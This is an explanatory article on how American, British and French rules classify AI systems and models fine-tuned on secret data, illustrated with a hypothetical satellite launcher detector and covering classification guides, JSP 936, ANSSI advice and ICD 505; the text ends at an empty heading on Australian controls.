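# How governments classify AI systems whose models or training data are more secret than their software

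## What exactly is classified in an AI system?

Governments classify information whose disclosure would harm national security. Officials give it a security classification, such as Secret or Top Secret, which determines who may see it, which computers may hold it and whether allies may have a copy. The people who devised these rules had paper in mind, such as reports, maps, cables and photographs, where a reader can point to the part that has to stay secret. An AI system is harder to label because most of it may be ordinary software that anyone can download, while the model, the file that makes it useful to an army or an intelligence service, was trained on secret data. Officials can therefore infer very little about how to treat the model from the fact that the code is public.

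### Levels, compartments and nationality

The American rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government, described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). It sets three levels according to the damage to national security that an official can reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. All other information is unclassified, though agencies restrict some of it too.

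Britain also has three levels, but they do not match the American ones. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector produces, and its loss should cause no more than moderate damage. Staff add the suffix -SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL information that would interest a hostile party or the press. SECRET is for information whose compromise could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security or foreign relations. TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive information whose compromise would be expected to cause loss of life or exceptionally grave damage to military and intelligence work. Britain has no Confidential level and, in effect, no unclassified one, because even material that is already public counts as OFFICIAL once a department handles it, although it needs no special protection. The levels also depend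 on who is likely to try to obtain the information. At TOP SECRET, the Cabinet Office assumes hostile states that will spend heavily over long periods, and it requires Developed Vetting, the deepest background check, for anyone with regular access.

In both the United States and Britain, a person who wants to see a classified document needs a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, which is a work reason to see that particular information. Americans must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Some information is further restricted to a compartment, a category within a classification level. Only people admitted to the compartment may see what is in it, so two Secret files can have entirely different readers. The US order allows officials to create "special access programs" when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal criteria for access would not protect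 it. Those officials must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. US intelligence agencies have a similar arrangement called Sensitive Compartmented Information. In Britain, a codeword after the classification gives extra protection to a particular asset or event.

Access can also depend on nationality. A British official can mark SECRET or TOP SECRET material UK EYES ONLY. The official can instead mark it FIVE EYES ONLY, for the intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Foreigners whose country is left out of the marking may not read the material, even if they have the required clearance. The American equivalent is NOFORN, meaning no release to foreign nationals. An American agency needs a legal basis or the originating agency's consent to give another agency's secrets to a foreign government.

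### Classification is for information, accreditation is for computers

Classification applies to information, which the White House order defines broadly as any communicable knowledge or documentary material, whatever its physical form, that the US government owns, controls or had someone produce. This includes a file of numbers as well as a memo. The order separately defines an "automated information system" as an assembly of hardware, software or firmware that processes data, and it requires agencies to keep unauthorised people out of systems that hold classified information.

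The glossary kept by NIST, the US standards institute, defines accreditation as a formal declaration that a computer system may operate at an acceptable level of risk, given its technical, managerial and procedural safeguards. US agencies now usually call this authorization, or an "authorization to operate". British defence is moving away from the term "accreditation". The Ministry of Defence (MOD) used to require security approval before any system could store or process official information, under *Rule 10*, which it has since withdrawn. *Secure by Design* (2023), from the ministry's technology arm, Defence Digital, announced the end of that approach because projects often added security only at the end. *DART Accreditation and What MOD Assurance Looks Like in 2026*, from the consultancy Logiq, dates the change to July 2023 for new projects. Some form of approval survives across government.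 The Cabinet Office still treats information as compromised if someone opens it on a device that their organisation has neither accredited nor approved.

A file's classification can differ from the accreditation of the machine that stores it. A network approved for Secret information also holds many unclassified files, which remain unclassified. A Secret report posted on a public website is still Secret, because under the US order a leak does not by itself declassify anything.

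The word "system" can cover both an AI model and the machine it runs on, which makes the two easy to confuse. The US Department of Defense, DoD (2025), separates them in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which divides an AI system into a model and the infrastructure that runs it, including servers, cloud services and security monitoring. Only the infrastructure needs an authorization to operate. The model goes through a lighter security assessment, whose results are added to the infrastructure's file, and adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization. These rules do not determine the model's classification. The guide leaves out classification differences, except to note that systems for Sensitive Compartmented Information must follow existing policies. A March 2026 notice from the oversight office, ISOO (2026),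 likewise covers where information may go. Under the notice, government staff may not enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, infrastructure outside the agency's control or any environment not accredited for that information.

News reports about "classified AI" mostly concern accreditation, the approval to run a system on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon runs commercial frontier models both on its classified systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. A commercial model on a secret network can be identical to the one the vendor delivered, so running there does not make the model itself secret, although the secret documents it processes and the answers it produces need protection. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies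 train models on classified data*, which relays a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, generative models on classified networks had until then answered questions about secret data without being trained on it. The Pentagon was planning to let companies train copies of their models on classified data inside accredited data centres, after a trial on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Such training alters the model itself, so the model then needs its own classification decision.

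### The parts of an AI system

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a defence ministry wants to find one type of missile launcher in satellite images. Its engineers download a publicly available image-recognition model, which can already tell trucks from trees and buildings, and the open-source code that runs it. They then train the model further on several thousand Secret satellite images in which analysts have drawn a box around every launcher. They install the resulting system on a network approved for Secret data, where analysts give it new images each morning.

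The general model that was downloaded is called the base model, and its further training is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Weights are stored in separate files from the code. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied the public release of model weights, noted that developers can release or withhold weights, code, data and documentation separately, and that an open base model can become a closed system once someone customises it. The launcher detector is a closed system made by fine-tuning an open base model.

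| Part | In the launcher detector | What its disclosure could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The open-source program that loads images and runs the model | Nothing as published; sensor details if engineers write them in |
| Architecture | The public layout of the model's layers | Little, unless engineers adapt it to a secret sensor |
| Base model weights | Numbers that anyone can download | Nothing new, apart from the ministry's choice of model |
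| Fine-tuned or add-on weights | The numbers, or changes to them, after training on Secret images | How the launcher looks to the satellite, what fools the detector, perhaps traces of the images |
| Training data | Secret images with the analysts' boxes | How sharp the pictures are, where and when the satellite took them, what analysts can recognise |
| Retrieval store | Earlier reports on each site | Whatever the reports contain |
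| Prompts and logs | The images and coordinates that analysts submit, with times | Where the ministry is looking, and how often |
| Outputs | Boxes, coordinates and confidence scores | Where launchers are, and that the ministry knows |
| Test results | Hit rates and false alarms by terrain, weather and camouflage | How to hide a launcher |

The items in the top rows can reveal more than they appear to. Suppose a satellite records eleven bands of light, but an adversary believes it records four. The public model accepts the three colour channels of an ordinary photograph, so engineers widen its first layer to accept eleven. The model's layout then reveals the number of bands, even without the weights. A line of code that corrects for the satellite's altitude could also reveal secret information. Design knowledge is also hard to secure. The research organisation RAND contrasts weights, which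 an organisation can centralise and secure, with technical insights, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise.

Even revealing whether a particular item was in the training data may give away too much. *Securing Sensitive AI*, a blog post by the contractor Everforth ECS, describes the risk that an adversary works out that a particular satellite image was in the training set and learns something about the sensor from this. The labels are sensitive too, because a box around a vehicle under a tarpaulin shows that analysts can recognise it even when it is covered.

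Retrieval stores are more common with language models than with image recognisers. Retrieval means looking up documents when a question comes in and giving them to the model to read, without changing its weights. In the launcher case, the ministry might add a language model that reads earlier reports on a site and writes two lines of background under each detection. Those reports stay in a database, each with its own marking, and an administrator can delete any one of them.

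Prompts and logs can be sensitive even when no single item in them is secret. An analyst may submit only commercial pictures, but an adversary could learn what the ministry is worried about from a log of four hundred requests about the same valley in one week. Test results may be the most useful part to an adversary. If, hypothetically, the detector found 95 per cent of launchers in the open and 40 per cent under a certain kind of netting, one page of results would reveal which netting to buy. The US order lists "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" among the matters that officials may classify. Under DoD's guide, system owners disposing of an AI system must account for the data, weights and test results, as well as the software containers and web applications around the model.

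### How training turns images into numbers

To a computer, a satellite image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The model multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function and hands the results to the next layer, which does the same with weights of its own. At the end comes a score, say 0.3 for "launcher". If the analysts' box shows that there was a launcher, 0.3 is too low, and the training program measures the error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out for every weight *w* whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

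*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole set of images, usually in small batches and many times over. After *T* steps the fine-tuned weights are the base weights plus an accumulated change:

*w*(*T*) = *w*(0) − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ)

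Each *g* is the slope from one batch of images, and *g*ₜ is the slope from the last step, *T*. If the model has 25 million weights, a single Secret image changes a large share of them by tiny amounts, and each weight holds the sum of changes from thousands of images. Each later slope also depends on the earlier batches. The program computed *g*₂ with weights that *g*₁ had already changed, so removing the first batch afterwards would mean recomputing every later step.

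The secret part of the model is still easy to isolate as a whole. Anyone who has both the fine-tuned file and the public base file can subtract one from the other to get the exact change that the Secret images made. Engineers often store only a compact version of this change, as a small file of add-on weights, and leave the base model untouched. This makes marking easier because the public and sensitive numbers are in separate files, though the sensitive file itself can't be divided further.

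A weights file can't be divided into classified and unclassified portions the way a paper document can. The US order requires the agency that originates a classified document to show which portions are classified, at what level, and which are not, so a reviewer can black out the Secret paragraphs and release the rest. The order defines a document as any recorded information in any medium, which seems to include a weights file. But the weight in position 14,000,000 might be −0.0317, and that number is not about the launcher, the satellite or any image. Blacking it out would make the detector very slightly worse at everything and remove no identifiable fact. Researchers can link some groups of weights to some kinds of behaviour, but not precisely enough to decide which weights could be released.

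Model weights are more like classified equipment than paper documents. In British policy, a Cabinet Office footnote extends "information" to physical assets that are classified because of what they can reveal. Staff do not normally mark these assets; a separate document records their classification. A piece of radar equipment contains no written secrets, but an engineer who takes it apart may still learn what the government wanted to hide. Weights may reveal secrets in the same way. Experiments are needed to determine how much an adversary could extract from them, including how far a model memorises its training images.

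### Different levels inside one detector

In the launcher case, the open-source code and the base weights are unclassified in the United States, and in Britain they are OFFICIAL with no need for protection. Copying them onto a Secret network does not change their classification, provided the engineers have written nothing sensitive into the code. Many commercial developers keep their base models' weights as trade secrets, but that does not make the weights state secrets.

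The fine-tuned weights would be Secret at least, under the usual rule that a model is classified no lower than its training data. An add-on file would be Secret for the same reason, and could be stored on the same disk as an unclassified base model.

The detector's outputs can differ in classification. A detection in a Secret image would normally be Secret, because it reveals where the satellite was pointing and what it could make out. If an analyst runs the detector on a press photograph of a military parade, the output "launcher, 0.98" is of almost no use to an adversary, who already knows the launcher was there. A detection that confirms a report from an agent inside the missile force might belong at Top Secret and in a compartment once an analyst combines the two in writing. To use the detector on material of that last kind, a ministry has to install the same public code, with the same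 weights, on a Top Secret network.

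## Who decides the classification, and how?

In the United States, only certain officials may declare information secret for the first time, which is called original classification. Everyone else who marks a document does derivative classification, which means applying a decision one of those officials has already made. The engineers who fine-tuned the launcher detector may mark a copy of a Secret image themselves. But if the weights reveal something no official has ruled on, the engineers have to ask for a decision.

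### The American procedure

Executive Order 13526, reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets four conditions for original classification. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The US government must own or control the information, or the information must have been produced by or for the government. The information must concern at least one of eight subjects. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified.

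The authority to classify belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads the president designates, and officials with written delegations. Only the first three can delegate the power to classify at Top Secret. Everyone with the authority must take yearly training, which includes how to avoid classifying too much, and officials who miss it lose the authority until they complete it. Hundreds of Pentagon officials can classify, according to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

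The eight subjects are:

- military plans, weapons and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological and economic matters related to national security
- programmes to safeguard nuclear materials and facilities
- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and projects
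- weapons of mass destruction

The list does not mention AI, but its categories can cover information about AI systems. A launcher detector is arguably an intelligence method, and its hit rate is a capability of a system. Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to spare an agency embarrassment or to restrain competition. If the detector misses most launchers under netting, an official can classify its miss rate because the figure would help an enemy hide launchers, but not to spare the agency embarrassment over the detector's cost.

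The damage from disclosure is harder to describe for model weights than for a photograph. An official can see how sharp a satellite image is, but needs engineers to explain what an adversary could extract from a file of 25 million numbers. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (DoD Manual 5200.45, 2025) tells officials to be ready to describe the specific damage in writing if someone challenges the marking, requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act or raises it in court.

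For every decision, the official must set a date or an event after which the information is automatically declassified. If the official cannot settle on one within ten years, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 if the information will stay sensitive longer. Only information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can be classified for more than 25 years from the start. The length of classification does not depend on the level, so a Confidential fact can stay classified for longer than a Top Secret one.

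The White House order encourages and expects people with access to information to challenge its marking in good faith, whether they think the classification level is too high or that unclassified information should be secret. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution and offer a review by an impartial official or panel. Challengers can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials and experts. The panel's rulings bind the whole government, and an agency can appeal only to the president. Under a notice that ISOO (2026) issued in August, the rulings also set precedents, and agencies must rewrite their classification guidance to match. One ruling on a weights file could therefore change how every agency treats similar files. Such a ruling might take a long time, because the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August. More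 than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO.

On the public record, the 2009 order still governed classification at the start of December 2026, despite at least one attempt at reform. By June 2024 the Biden administration had begun a review of the classification system, led by the National Security Council, according to Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* (2024). No replacement had followed by August 2026, and ISOO's list of notices, which runs to 4 November 2026, does not mention a new or amended order.

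### How officials write a classification guide

An official cannot rule on every document, so the order requires agencies to prepare security classification guides. A guide lists the elements of a programme and the classification of each, and staff mark their documents by looking up the relevant line. At the Pentagon, every original classification decision has to go into a guide.

The official who signs a classification guide must be responsible for the programme or be the department's senior official for classification. The signatory must also have authority to classify at the highest level in the guide, so someone who can classify only up to Secret cannot sign a guide that includes a Top Secret item. If several officials made the decisions, the guide must show who approved each one.

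The Department of Defense manual sets out thirteen steps for writing a classification guide. After checking that the information is eligible for classification, the writers search an index of existing guides, because an official may not originally classify something that another official has already classified. They then work out what gives the programme its advantage. The manual suggests dozens of questions for this, including what the system does better than anything like it, what other countries already know and how long the lead will last. The writers also look for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. In the case of the launcher detector, the adversary knows what its own launchers look like, but probably not how they look to an American satellite or which of its camouflage nets work.

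Next, the writers split the programme into elements specific enough for someone outside it to apply. Each element needs a level, a reason from the order's eight subjects and a declassification date. The levels follow the order's scale of damage, and the manual adds a test of lost capability. A loss that stops one or more of a system's primary functions points to Confidential, and a loss that stops a significant proportion of them points to Secret. Top Secret is for catastrophic loss. Under each classified element, the writers add three short statements on why the information is valuable, what damage its disclosure would do and what staff can say about the subject in unclassified conversation.

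The manual forbids ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" and the phrase "at a minimum". If an element can fall at different levels, each case needs its own line. A guide therefore can't simply repeat the inheritance rule, under which a model takes *at least* the classification of its training data. The guide has to give a level for the weights and describe exactly when it applies.

The guide's drafters compare it with guides for similar systems elsewhere in the department before it is final. The official must then review it every five years, or sooner if the programme changes significantly. An urgent decision can go out as a memo, but the memo must use the same table format and become part of a guide within a year.

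The Pentagon is trying to speed up classification. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools built by the Air Force, ExecutiveGov reported. A limited version is due within 180 days, by early April 2027. If the pilot works, it will become the department's single digital reference for all original classification decisions. Feinberg said current procedures lead to incorrect classifications and keep data from other parts of the department. The tools may make a decision about model weights easier to look up, but an official must still make that decision first.

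### A short guide for the launcher detector

The table below illustrates this method with the hypothetical detector, as if an American programme office ran it. No government issued the table, and a real guide would have more lines and columns, including a column for restrictions on who may receive the information. "Derivative" means staff can copy the level from an existing source, and "original" means an authorised official has to decide it.

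| Element | Level | Reason | Declassify | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code as published | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | Already public |
| Source code containing secret sensor settings | Secret | See satellite guide | See satellite guide | Derivative |
| Base weights as downloaded | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | Already public |
| Training images | Secret | See imagery guide | See imagery guide | Derivative |
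| Labels: the analysts' boxes | Secret | Intelligence methods | 25 years | Derivative if the imagery guide covers what analysts can recognise; otherwise original |
| Fine-tuned or add-on weights | Secret | Intelligence methods; system capabilities | 25 years | Original |
| Overall hit and false-alarm rates | Confidential | System capabilities | When the detector leaves service, or after 10 years if sooner | Original |
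| Known failure cases, such as types of netting | Secret | System vulnerabilities | 25 years | Original |
| Detections in Secret images | Secret | See imagery guide | See imagery guide | Derivative |
| Detections in published photographs, without confidence scores | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | Original decision not to classify |

The manual's rules for hardware suggest how to treat the base weights. An ordinary commercial item cannot be classified just because it is a critical part of a secret product, unless someone has modified it to perform differently. Fine-tuning is such a modification, so by analogy the downloaded weights stay unclassified and the fine-tuned weights become eligible for classification. The connection between a commercial part and a secret programme can still be secret. If naming the base model would tell an adversary how to attack the detector, the guide needs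 a separate line for the name.

The manual also lists kinds of data that officials should consider classifying. The list includes accuracy, failure rates, resolution and test results, so whoever writes the guide is clearly prompted to consider the performance figures, but it does not include trained models. In the table, the overall hit rate is only Confidential because a single average gives an enemy little to act on. The failure cases are Secret because they would show an enemy which netting to buy.

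For the fine-tuned weights, the statement of value might be that analysts can search a whole region in a morning. The statement of damage might be that an adversary with the file could run it on pictures of its own camouflaged launchers and change the camouflage until the detector missed them. The third statement might allow staff to say in unclassified conversation that the department uses machine learning to search satellite images. The damage statement assumes that the adversary can run the model and has suitable pictures, so the official would need to check both assumptions with engineers before signing.

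Elements have to be narrow because related details can differ in how much they reveal. One detection in a press photograph reveals almost nothing, but an adversary with thousands of confidence scores on public photographs could work out where the detector tends to fail, which the failure-case line is supposed to protect. The table therefore allows staff to share the box but not the score.

### Where a derivative classifier runs out of sources

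The order lets people without classification authority mark material when they reproduce, extract or summarise classified information, or when they follow a classification guide. Several items in the detector easily fit these categories. A copied training image keeps the original's marking. A detection in a Secret image is a fact extracted from that image, and an analyst's report on ten such detections is a summary of them.

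Performance figures, such as the detector's hit rate, come from the engineers' tests rather than from the training images. An official may already have covered such figures in a guide for image-recognition systems. If not, the hit rate is new information and needs an original classification decision.

The weights are harder to categorize. The order's definition of derivative classification includes generating classified information "in new form", which might describe training well. On that reading, the engineers can mark the weights Secret because the images are Secret. They would then have to list their sources and give the weights the longest declassification period among them. If 4,999 images are declassified after ten years and one stays Secret for 25, the weights would stay Secret for 25 years, even though that one image may have left no recoverable trace in them.

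Copying the training images' marking onto the model is quick and cautious, but the marking shows only how sensitive each image is, not which of its secrets are still in the weights after training. A model that memorised the images closely enough for an adversary to reconstruct them gets the same level as one that learned only the outline of a launcher, which anyone could learn from photographs of a parade. Copying the marking can also miss a secret that no single image contains, such as how well the satellite and the detector work together. The order has a separate test for compilation, the combining of harmless items into a more sensitive whole, but an authorised official has to apply it.

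An original decision on weights is therefore the sounder course, at least once for each kind of model. Under the White House order, a person without classification authority who creates something that seems to need classifying must protect it as if it were classified and send it promptly to the agency responsible for the subject. That agency has 30 days to decide. If the detector belongs to one agency and uses images from another, both may need to be involved. Under the Pentagon's manual, authority over foreign information, such as an ally's images, stays with the government that supplied it.

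The official does not need to rule again each time the engineers retrain the detector. A well-written line might cover "weights fine-tuned on Secret satellite images to detect missile launchers", and staff could then mark each later version derivatively. The line would no longer fit if the engineers added images from a better satellite or trained the detector to find a different target. Changes like these should prompt a review before the five-year one is due.

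### Britain leaves the decision to the originator

In Britain, the person or organisation that creates the information, known as the originator, judges what harm its compromise would do and picks the level. There is no equivalent of the American official with original classification authority. The Cabinet Office describes the system as administrative rather than statutory, and individuals are accountable for their own security decisions. The policy covers all information that people create or handle for the government, so it has no list of eligible subjects.

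Originators choose a level by comparing the likely harm with descriptions under headings such as military operations and international relations. Moderate, short-term damage to the effectiveness of military operations belongs at OFFICIAL, while damage that would make military tasks impossible, or a current or future capability unusable, belongs at SECRET. Suppose an adversary obtained the launcher detector's weights and learned to defeat it with camouflage. If British engineers could retrain the detector within a fortnight, the originator might argue that the harm was short-term. SECRET would be easier to justify if the same camouflage would also fool the next version. Either way, the weights would also need protection if someone could recover secrets about the training images from them.

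This gives an originator more room for judgement but less help than an American engineer has. The person fine-tuning a model can classify its weights without waiting for a senior official's ruling, but two teams may classify similar models at different levels. Departments limit this inconsistency by issuing local policies, which can add to the Cabinet Office's baseline controls but cannot weaken them.

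Contractors need the decision in writing, since a company that trains a model for the Ministry of Defence may know little about what an adversary would want from it. The ministry can send a Security Aspects Letter, which lists the sensitive parts of a contract and the classification of each. A Security Grading Guide does a similar job for a project or a piece of equipment. Both are already used for unmarked physical assets such as radar equipment, and they would also suit weights, because a contractor who opens a weights file sees only numbers. The ministry could use a letter to grade the training images, the fine-tuned weights and the test results separately, much as the American table does. Departments do not normally publish the letters for particular contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how often they mention weights.

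### The Pentagon's guide for language models

The Pentagon set out to write a classification guide for AI. In August 2023 it created Task Force Lima to study generative AI, particularly large language models, according to the *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In February 2024 the task force's commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, said that a guide was one of the things he had to deliver and that he could not call the mission complete without it. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that his staff were also helping an interagency team write guidelines for the whole government.

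Lugo gave few details of what the guide would contain. When an audience member asked about language models that combine unclassified data and reveal something secret, he said several people had already asked him the same thing that day. He worried that a model could combine maintenance manuals with scraps of operational information to work out where a unit would be and when, and added that it might be hard to tell whether the model's answer was true. This problem concerns a model's outputs, so a guide that solved it would not necessarily settle how to classify fine-tuned weights. Lugo hinted that the guide would also cover models that handle more secret data.

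The task force finished in 2024, but the public record does not show whether it completed the classification guide. In October of that year, DefenseScoop reported that there were still questions about the group's outputs as its deadline approached. In December the head of the CDAO, Radha Plumb, told reporters that the group had analysed hundreds of possible uses of AI, sorted them into 15 areas and submitted a detailed report. DefenseScoop's account of her remarks did not mention a classification guide. The office released only an executive summary of the report. The page for the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the team that took over the work, has the summary available for download, along with a toolkit for generative AI and a lexicon.

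The task force may have finished its guide for language models without publishing it, and the guide could be in use on the Pentagon's networks today. The department's manual does not authorise the public release of classification guides, even unclassified ones, because a list of what a programme protects could help an enemy.

No public version of the interagency guidelines has appeared under that description. This is harder to explain, since a document meant for the whole government would have many more readers. The only notice on ISOO's list with AI in its title dates from March 2026 and covers where staff may enter classified information.

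## What do the rules say about models trained on classified data?

Under Britain's published rule, a defence model developed with secret data takes at least the classification of that data. France's cybersecurity agency gives similar advice. American intelligence agencies follow a different rule, which depends partly on whether the model could reproduce secret data. The other public American guidance on AI sets no level for trained weights. So British engineers who fine-tuned the launcher detector on Secret images would know its minimum level immediately, but American engineers would have to wait for an official to decide.

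### Britain's compulsory rule

Britain's rule is in paragraph 168 of the Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936. Models developed with classified data "must assume at least the same classification". Teams must also consider whether the aggregation of the data, the British term for compilation, calls for a higher level. The ministry uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice.

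In the directive's cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. It says teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This leeway probably matters less for classification than for reliability tests, because labelling a weights file needs no new tool. An originator who trained a model on SECRET images and handled the weights as OFFICIAL would also have to justify that choice under the Cabinet Office's policy.

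The directive covers defence projects only, so it does not bind intelligence agencies outside the Ministry of Defence, such as GCHQ and MI5. The public version dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review it at least every two years. In October 2025 the ministry still called the directive its principal policy framework for AI. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that officials were by then considering an update to their wider approach to AI. In December the panel discussed trust, human control and the security risks of AI agents, but the minutes do not mention classification.

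Britain may have more detailed, unpublished rules on weights. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence AI teams made with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, the directive's second part, which contains practical guidance, is not public. The ministry also replaced references to its internal policies in the published first part with the words "extant internal policy".

### French advice on sensitivity

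ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, advises in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) that a model inherits the sensitivity of the data used to train or retrain it, because the model can produce answers close to that data. The agency calls this "regurgitation". It recommends planning as if anyone who can use a trained model could also access the data behind it. The main evidence for or against this assumption comes from experiments on how much of that data people can recover.

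Sensitive information is a broader category than classified information. ANSSI's examples of it include private details and project references, and its sentence on models inheriting sensitivity does not mention the French secrecy levels, Secret and Très Secret. The guide is about large language models in public bodies and private companies, so it applies to an image-recognition model like the launcher detector only by analogy. Its reasoning holds for image models if they also retain traces of their training data.

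Most of the guide is advice, but French public administrations must apply the government's existing rule on cloud hosting to a model as well as its data, because the model inherits the data's sensitivity. ANSSI also says that models may share graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing, only if the models have the same sensitivity and security requirements. A ministry with one model trained on public documents and another trained on sensitive ones would need separate chips for them.

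The British directive sets the sensitivity of the training data as the minimum for the model, so the model can be classified higher. The French text, from ANSSI, gives the model the same sensitivity as its data. A team that followed that sentence literally would have no prompt to ask whether the finished model should be classified higher than any of the images it was trained on.

### The American intelligence rule

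The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies and sets rules for their use of AI in a directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI later made a technical amendment to reflect the new president's repeal of an order on diversity, and it lists the directive among its intelligence directives.

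Under ICD 505, an official with original classification authority must set the classification of an AI, "its contents, its derived outputs, and its processes". The official must consider whether compiling information affects its classification, and may record the decision in a security classification guide, which staff then apply derivatively. "Contents" presumably covers weights, although the directive does not name them there. Engineers at intelligence agencies therefore cannot simply copy the marking of the training images onto the model, but must apply an authorised official's decision. The White House order leaves open whether engineers may copy the marking.

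In a separate decision, each agency's chief AI officer must judge whether an AI could reasonably "reveal or recreate" the classified data it has encountered. If it could, its outputs by default take the highest classification level and the most restrictive markings of all that data. Otherwise, staff mark its outputs as they would comparable material produced without AI.

The same finding affects where the model may run. The computer that holds an AI must be approved for the data the AI works with, the data it could reveal and the capabilities the AI itself reveals. If the launcher detector's weights could reveal Secret images, they would have to stay on a machine approved for Secret data. In practice this is close to the British rule, except that British teams apply theirs without first making a finding about the particular model.

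The two American decisions can differ. The chief AI officer might find that nobody could recover any images from the launcher detector, while the classification official might still classify its weights as Secret because they show which launchers the United States can spot. The directive seems to allow for this by listing the AI's own capabilities separately from the data it could reveal.

ICD 505 leaves the method for testing whether a model could reveal or recreate data to guidelines from the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who must also settle disagreements between agencies over the same question. Agencies could reach opposite findings about the same model if they test it differently. One might ask whether ordinary analysts could extract an image from it, while another might assume an adversary who has stolen the weights and has months to work on them.

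The directive exempts free public AI tools from all but some rules on risk, as long as the agency uses them on the same terms as everyone else and has not modified them. An agency that fine-tunes such a tool loses the exemption for it. AI that a parent department supplies to one of its intelligence agencies is also exempt if nobody uses it for intelligence and it does not run on intelligence networks. The Pentagon contains several intelligence agencies, so two models there can fall under different rules.

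ICD 505's rules on risk management and impact assessments draw on NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum in June 2026, and that the new one requires annual review of key national security guidance. The directive's paragraphs on classification do not cite NSM-25, so its repeal does not obviously change them.

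### Guidance for the rest of the US government

Agencies outside the intelligence community have no equivalent public rule for weights. The March 2026 notice from ISOO, which bars staff from entering classified information into unaccredited AI systems, says the existing orders on secret and controlled information apply in full to AI. It advises agencies to update their own policies and to consult classification staff and the heads of information technology and security before allowing secrets on an AI system. The notice does not address how to classify a model trained on secrets, so officials have to rely on the general procedure in the White House order.

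The notice defines an "open" AI system as one that takes in new information as it runs and may change its outputs or internal parameters in response. A "closed" system stays the same until its developers or administrators change it. This differs from most writing about AI, where an open model is one whose weights anyone can download. The notice also defines an "asymmetric" system, which can take in outside information but does not pass on what users enter beyond their session or some other set boundary.

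By these definitions, a model with public weights is closed if it runs on an isolated laptop and nobody updates it. A commercial chatbot that learns from its users is open even if the company keeps its weights secret. The launcher detector is closed in both senses, because outsiders cannot get its fine-tuned weights and only the engineers can change them.

The distinction matters for classification, though the notice does not discuss this. Suppose an agency runs an open system on a network approved for Secret data, and the system adjusts its weights after each analyst's question. It would absorb secrets without anyone starting a training project, so nobody would have an obvious occasion to ask for a classification decision.

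The authorization rules in the Pentagon's guide to AI cybersecurity treat the model and the machine separately. The model's assessment includes checks for tampering, a review of the code and an examination of its suppliers. The model also needs a software bill of materials, a list of its software components. A model can pass all of these checks without anyone deciding whether its weights are Secret.

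The guide uses the word "inheritance" to mean that a model can rely on security measures already present in the infrastructure that runs it, such as the server's access controls. Under the inheritance rule for classification, a model instead takes on the secrecy level of its data. An engineer who reads that a model "inherits" from an approved Secret server could easily confuse the two.

When teams plan how to secure their data, the Pentagon's guide advises cybersecurity staff, data scientists and data owners to discuss the risks of aggregating information with classification authorities. System owners should also examine the system's outputs at least every time it comes up for re-authorization, and consider whether to change its category. The category is a rating of the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. It guides the choice of security measures and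 does not replace a marking such as Secret.

These recommendations are guidance, and the Pentagon's components can choose how to carry them out within existing policy. The guide also recommends storing models in a secure catalogue where other teams can find and fine-tune them for new tasks. Those teams would need to know each model's classification before copying it, which makes the lack of a rule for classifying weights more of a problem.

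### Australian controls without a level for the model

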